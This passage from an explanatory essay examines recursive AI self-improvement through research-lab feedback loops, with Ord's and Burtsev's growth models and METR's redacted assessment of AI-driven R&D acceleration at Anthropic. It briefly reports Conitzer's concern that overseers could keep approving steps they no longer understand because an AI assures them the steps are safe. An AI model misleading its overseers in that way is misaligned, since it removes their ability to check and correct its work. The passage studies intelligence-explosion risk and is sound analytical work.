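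| Darwin Gödel Machine | Unchanged | Yes for the agent's code, but not for the model that writes the changes |
| AlphaEvolve | Unchanged, though it sped up the training of later models | Only indirectly, when people train the next model |
| autoresearch | Unchanged in the agent, new in the small model it trains | No |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly reached strong self-improvement, and they class virtually all current systems as weak. This is right under Yampolskiy's definition, which requires a program to keep making significant improvements that become more substantial over time. A looser definition requires that the improving process itself improve. EURISKO and the Darwin Gödel Machine both met it to a small degree, but neither led to a takeoff. This fits the earlier compiler example, in which an AI that gets better at searching still slows down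 if the remaining gains become harder to find faster than its search improves.

Zhang and colleagues think current models lack a more basic ability. They propose that an AI can keep improving on its own only if it can simulate its own workings well enough to see what to change. They draw an analogy with the mathematician John von Neumann's suggestion that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build more complex ones. They find no evidence that language models can fully simulate themselves in this way, and they admit that this judgement about present designs does not follow from their mathematics alone.

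An AI may not need complete self-knowledge, since it could improve language models as engineers do, by training new ones and testing them, without knowing what most of the weights do. But none of the programs in the table that use a language model changes the weights of the model that does the improving, though a few experimental systems do. GENOME, for example, evolves small sets of extra weights that attach to an existing model. To replace a leading model altogether, an AI would need a full training run, with its own data and chips, and a long series of experiments beforehand.

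## Self-improvement through a research laboratory, and whether it sustains itself

AI companies now use their existing models to help with the experiments and training runs that produce a leading model. An improvement leads to a better model some months later by way of people, models and computers, without any program rewriting itself.

### How the loop works

One round of the loop at a company such as Anthropic goes roughly like this:

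1. Researchers choose a problem, such as making training cheaper or getting a model to handle longer tasks.
2. The current model writes and debugs code, suggests experiments and analyses results.
3. The company has a limited number of chips, so people decide which experiments to run and which results to trust.
4. The company trains a new model, using the changes that worked.
5. It tests the new model. Researchers then start using it in place of the old one.

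Yudkowsky's seed AI would have changed its own parts and benefited straight away. A language model in a laboratory works on the code and data that will produce a different model, so only its successor benefits. This is closer to Good's older picture, in which each machine designs the next, except that people in the laboratory still do much of the designing.

Writers disagree about whether to call this recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor without human involvement. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses it for everything from people doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, even if the gains soon run out.

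Vincent Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a working group at an AI safety event in October 2026. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, and soon realised that it needed a clearer definition of the term. Conitzer thinks recursive self-improvement already seems to be happening if the definition allows people to do some of the steps. He worried more about an AI that does everything except supply its own hardware and approve its own proposals. The people in charge might go on approving steps they no longer understood because the AI told them the steps were safe.

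Conitzer also ran a small experiment as an ordinary user. He asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so without further instructions. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, with some success. The experiment shows that an AI can carry out many of the steps, but because the new model was nowhere near as capable as the AI that made it, it doesn't show that an AI can produce a better successor.

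Yudkowsky's argument about feedback still applies to a laboratory, because a better model can help to make the next one better. His argument about speed applies much less well, because he assumed that an AI could often see why a change would help, whereas a laboratory usually has to train a model to find out. But the laboratory loop can start earlier than he expected, since it doesn't require an AI that understands its own design.

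### When each step makes the next one quicker

Suppose an improvement doubles the speed of research, and the next improvement of the same size takes *k* times as much work. The time a step takes is the work divided by the speed, so each step takes *k*/2 times as long as the one before. If the first step takes a year, the result depends on *k* as follows:

| *k* | Months for the first four steps | What happens next |
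|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | Any number of steps fits into 24 months |
| 1.5 | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 | Any number of steps fits into 48 months |
| 2 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Research speed keeps doubling once a year |
| 3 | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | Each doubling takes half as long again as the last |

The steps get shorter whenever *k* is below 2. When *k* is 1.5, each step takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the first step takes 12 months, all the steps together take 12/(1 − 0.75) = 48 months. The first ten take about 45 months and make research 1,024 times as fast, and all the later ones would fit into the remaining three months.

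Even when *k* is 3, research keeps getting faster, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *k* is 4, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and research speed grows linearly.

Ord credits the case where *k* is 1 to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AIs doing the research that keeps computers getting faster. Solomonoff's numbers give the same four-year series as Yudkowsky's 1996 essay. Ord points out that keeping chips on their historical trend has in fact taken more and more labour and money.

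Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) made the returns on reinvested intelligence the key issue. Here, those returns depend on *k* and on how much faster research becomes at each step. If each step tripled research speed instead of doubling it, the steps would get shorter for any *k* below 3.

Economists write the same problem as an equation. In a version that Ord discusses, *A* is the efficiency of AI and *L* is the amount of research labour:

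d*A*/d*t* = *δL*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *δ* is each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β is higher if new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

If AIs do all the research, labour is the available computing power, *C*, multiplied by the AIs' efficiency, *A*. Substituting *L* = *CA* into the equation gives *A* a total exponent of 1 + λ − β. With fixed computing power, growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers add more than the rising difficulty takes away.

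Duplication can turn a speedup into a slowdown. Suppose *k* is 1.5 and each step doubles the number of AI researchers, but λ is only 0.5. Twice as many researchers then produce only 1.41 times as much progress, so each step takes 1.5/1.41, or about 1.06, times as long as the one before.

Ord notes that this model describes an explosion in efficiency, since a company running ever more copies of the same AI gets more labour but not a more intelligent AI. He thinks the model probably gives a lower limit on what could happen, because the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

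### Training and testing take time

When *k* is 1.5, the later steps would have to take days, then seconds, then less than a second. No laboratory could train a new model that fast. Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes the "generation time". He shows that growth can reach infinity by a particular date only if the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. Halving it every round is enough. Rounds of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on don't shrink quickly enough, because their total length grows without limit.

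The generation time probably has a minimum. Suppose half of the first twelve-month step is a training run that nobody can shorten, and *k* is 1.5 for the other half. The steps then take 12, 10.5, 9.4 and 8.5 months, approaching six, so research speed eventually doubles about twice a year. If the minimum were one month, research speed would eventually double every month, matching the slower of the growth rates Hanson expected for the whole economy. An intelligence explosion could therefore settle into a steady rate and still be extremely fast.

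Ord thinks it quite plausible that growth will go through roughly three stages. It first speeds up as AIs take over research from people, then continues at a steady, much faster rate once the time between AI generations stops falling, and finally levels off as the AIs approach some limit. Different parts of the self-improvement loop also run at different speeds. A new way of printing chips might take decades, a better training method takes months, and an AI can rewrite the code around it in seconds. Ord expects improvements to that code to run out soonest if the model itself stays the same, as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

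The shortage of computing power for experiments also limits the loop. If a laboratory has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month, and AI raises the number of ideas from 200 to 2,000, the laboratory still tests 100. It gains only if the AI also helps it choose or design better tests.

Mikhail Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this kind of loss into a model of the whole laboratory, including its people. The model has a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

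*R* = *χa*/*σ*

In this formula, *a* is how much a gain in AI ability could raise research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that gets through testing, training and the rest of the process, and *σ* is how much harder the gain makes further progress. If *R* is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one. If it is below 1, the effect dies away.

Suppose a small gain in AI ability could make research 3% more productive but makes the next gain 2% harder. If only half the benefit reaches the research, it becomes 1.5% more productive, so *R* is 0.75. If the laboratory finds better ways to check and use the AI's work, so that 80% of the benefit reaches the research, *R* rises to 1.2 and the loop sustains itself, although the AI is no more capable than before. Burtsev concludes that the loop does not begin to sustain itself at any particular level of intelligence. Yudkowsky's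 threshold, by contrast, depended on what the AI itself could understand.

In Burtsev's basic model, buying more chips or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing *R*. Extra chips can change *R*, however, if they let the laboratory use more of the AI's ideas. He also calculates how much delay slows the loop. If *R* is 1.2 and an improvement takes half a year to become a better research tool, an extra gain takes at least about 1.9 years to double, however fast the laboratory works.

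To illustrate what feedback can do, Burtsev sets up a world without it that reaches AGI after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. He then adds different amounts of feedback:

| Feedback | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 |
| *R* always below 1 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| *R* slightly above 1 for a while | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| Strongest case | 4.5 | 4.95 |

In the second row, a loop that never sustains itself still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the third, *R* falls back below 1 before the AI reaches human level, but the laboratory keeps the lead it gained. None of these figures is a forecast. Burtsev based the 24 years on surveys of experts, and because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback, he chose values that show different outcomes. He also assumes a fixed limit to what can be discovered, though he accepts that a new approach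 to AI could move it and start the process again.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. A small team from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on training compute, staffing and employees' views, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

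METR estimated that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for the true figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

The estimate relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years' progress in one year.

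METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Ben Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

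Whether a laboratory has doubled its pace can also depend on how its index converts ability into points. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen in roughly a straight line. Every rise of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on the removed material. It said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to read it.

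Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, because a company that knows exactly what made its research faster could speed up everyone's by publishing it. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

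NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic invited METR, which takes no payment for such work but receives access to models and free use of them. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November. Fast progress might attract investors but alarm regulators, so it is hard to say which result would have suited the company best.

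METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research.

### Twelve times, or less than two

Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure than METR did. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

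Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at half their work and doesn't help with the rest. A job that took 100 hours now takes 50 hours plus a little over four, so they finish it about 1.8 times as fast. The employees and METR could therefore both be roughly right, if the employees were thinking of the tasks they used AI for.

The same problem affects measures based on code. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, one reader considered a case where coding takes half of researchers' time and every project needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could then at most double the amount of useful code. A company can produce much more code than that, but some of it may test ideas that people would previously have rejected as not worth the time. Kwa warned that the assumptions in his post were his own and that others at METR disagreed with them.

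Anthropic also has an index of how much of its research Claude leads. The index doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude took over a quarter of the work and did it instantly, the company would finish in three-quarters of the time, or 1.33 times as fast. If Claude worked at human speed, the work would go faster only if people used the time they saved.

Anthropic's own estimates of acceleration are closer to METR's. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in its later report on Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Thezvi says that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace.

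The main figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 12 times | Employees' own estimates of how productive the best internal model makes them |
| 1.9 times | The growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 compared with before, including unreleased models |
| 1.7 times | An earlier estimate of the same change, without the newest models |
| 1.4 times | METR's estimate when it includes other companies' models |

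*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding that the pace had roughly doubled. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI by itself makes it about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with METR's confidence interval for the index gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. The evidence is therefore too imprecise to show whether AI has sped up Anthropic's research by more or less than a factor of two.

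Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the August report. Brinsa reports that its central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

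The exact number matters because Anthropic uses a threshold to decide when automated research calls for more caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Current measurements are much too imprecise to support a warning system that treats 1.97 and 2.03 differently.

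OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. This target concerns a future system's abilities, so it neither supports nor contradicts a figure for how much research has already sped up. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

A laboratory may double its speed without having a self-improvement loop that sustains itself. Its employees might get a better AI assistant, double their pace once and then stay at that speed. Showing that the loop sustains itself would require evidence that each improvement in AI raises research productivity by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.

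METR's comparison doesn't separate these effects, because AI assistance isn't the only thing that can offset the rising difficulty. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but compute growing at its usual rate also helps. Suppose research becomes 40% harder every year, and a growing supply of chips exactly makes up for this, so progress is steady. AI assistance then raises the pace by 30% a year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the pace would instead be multiplied by 1.3/1.4 each year, a fall of about 7%. Although AI helps a great deal in this example, the acceleration depends on people continuing to buy more chips.

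Burtsev similarly argues that fast progress can come from a loop with *R* below 1 if people put enough effort and computing power into it, and that a loop whose *R* has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. He says we can't separately estimate from existing evidence how much AI helps research, how much of that help gets through, or how quickly research gets harder. One would have to estimate these over several successive rounds.

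Burtsev also cites work by Cunningham and colleagues, who express a closely related condition using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. For example, if a 1% improvement in AI led to research that improved AI by another 0.5%, the following rounds would add 0.25%, 0.125% and so on, for a total of 2%. If each round added as much as the one before, the total would grow without limit. Their threshold is therefore 1, like Burtsev's. The agreement between two different models makes the condition more credible, but it doesn't show which side of the threshold any laboratory is on.

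AI can help research a good deal while the loop stays far below the threshold. If *R* were 0.1 to 0.2, for example, the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. An improvement would lead to further improvements totalling only 11% to 25% of its own size before the effect died out. Research could still speed up by a useful amount, as Burtsev's second scenario shows.

Any estimate of *R* could go out of date quickly, because the strength of the loop changes as models take on more of the work. Estimates from public models also miss whatever companies are using internally. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whose forecast thezvi quotes, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's result. thezvi writes that simply extending the trend would put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but this assumes that *k* will stay low,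 which nobody has measured.

METR saw no evidence of any major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the following 12 months. But it said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these obstacles, so outsiders can't judge the evidence that bears most directly on whether the loop will continue.

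Ord warns that even perfect data for a limited period couldn't show whether growth would run away, because that depends on what happens later. For example, if an AI's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, its growth keeps speeding up but its ability always remains finite. He suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times.

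The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. This looks like a generation time of a month or two, but it may be longer, because work on one model can begin before the previous one is ready. In that case, a new model appears every month or two without much help from the one before it.

### What 25 researchers expected

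For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Severin Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers how they thought the loop would develop, a year before METR's assessment. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 worked at the leading AI companies, four had previously done so, and most of the others were academics.

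Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which models get better at coding, then take on parts of research by themselves, and eventually carry out whole research projects. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

They were much less sure that this would lead to explosive growth. They raised technical doubts about it in 16 interviews. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some of those who mentioned computing power saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent an explosion. One researcher objected to treating self-improvement as something that would suddenly start working one day, because the change seemed much more gradual to him.

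Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. One professor said academics think that anyone who isn't criticising doesn't know enough. Both groups have reasons to be biased. Companies gain from impressive predictions, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join them. Academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like crackpots.

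The numbers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and seven of the 25 participants came from a search for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, so those seven were already interested in the topic. Ten came through recommendations and professional contacts. Field did the main analysis alone and used Claude to sort some of the answers into categories. The interviews are more useful as a record of people's reasons for their views.

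Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part would be telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI can easily produce many of both. One PhD student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle to do this, and that a few exceptional ideas account for much of the value. According to McCandlish, METR found in 2026 that AI still couldn't make the most important contributions to model training on its own.
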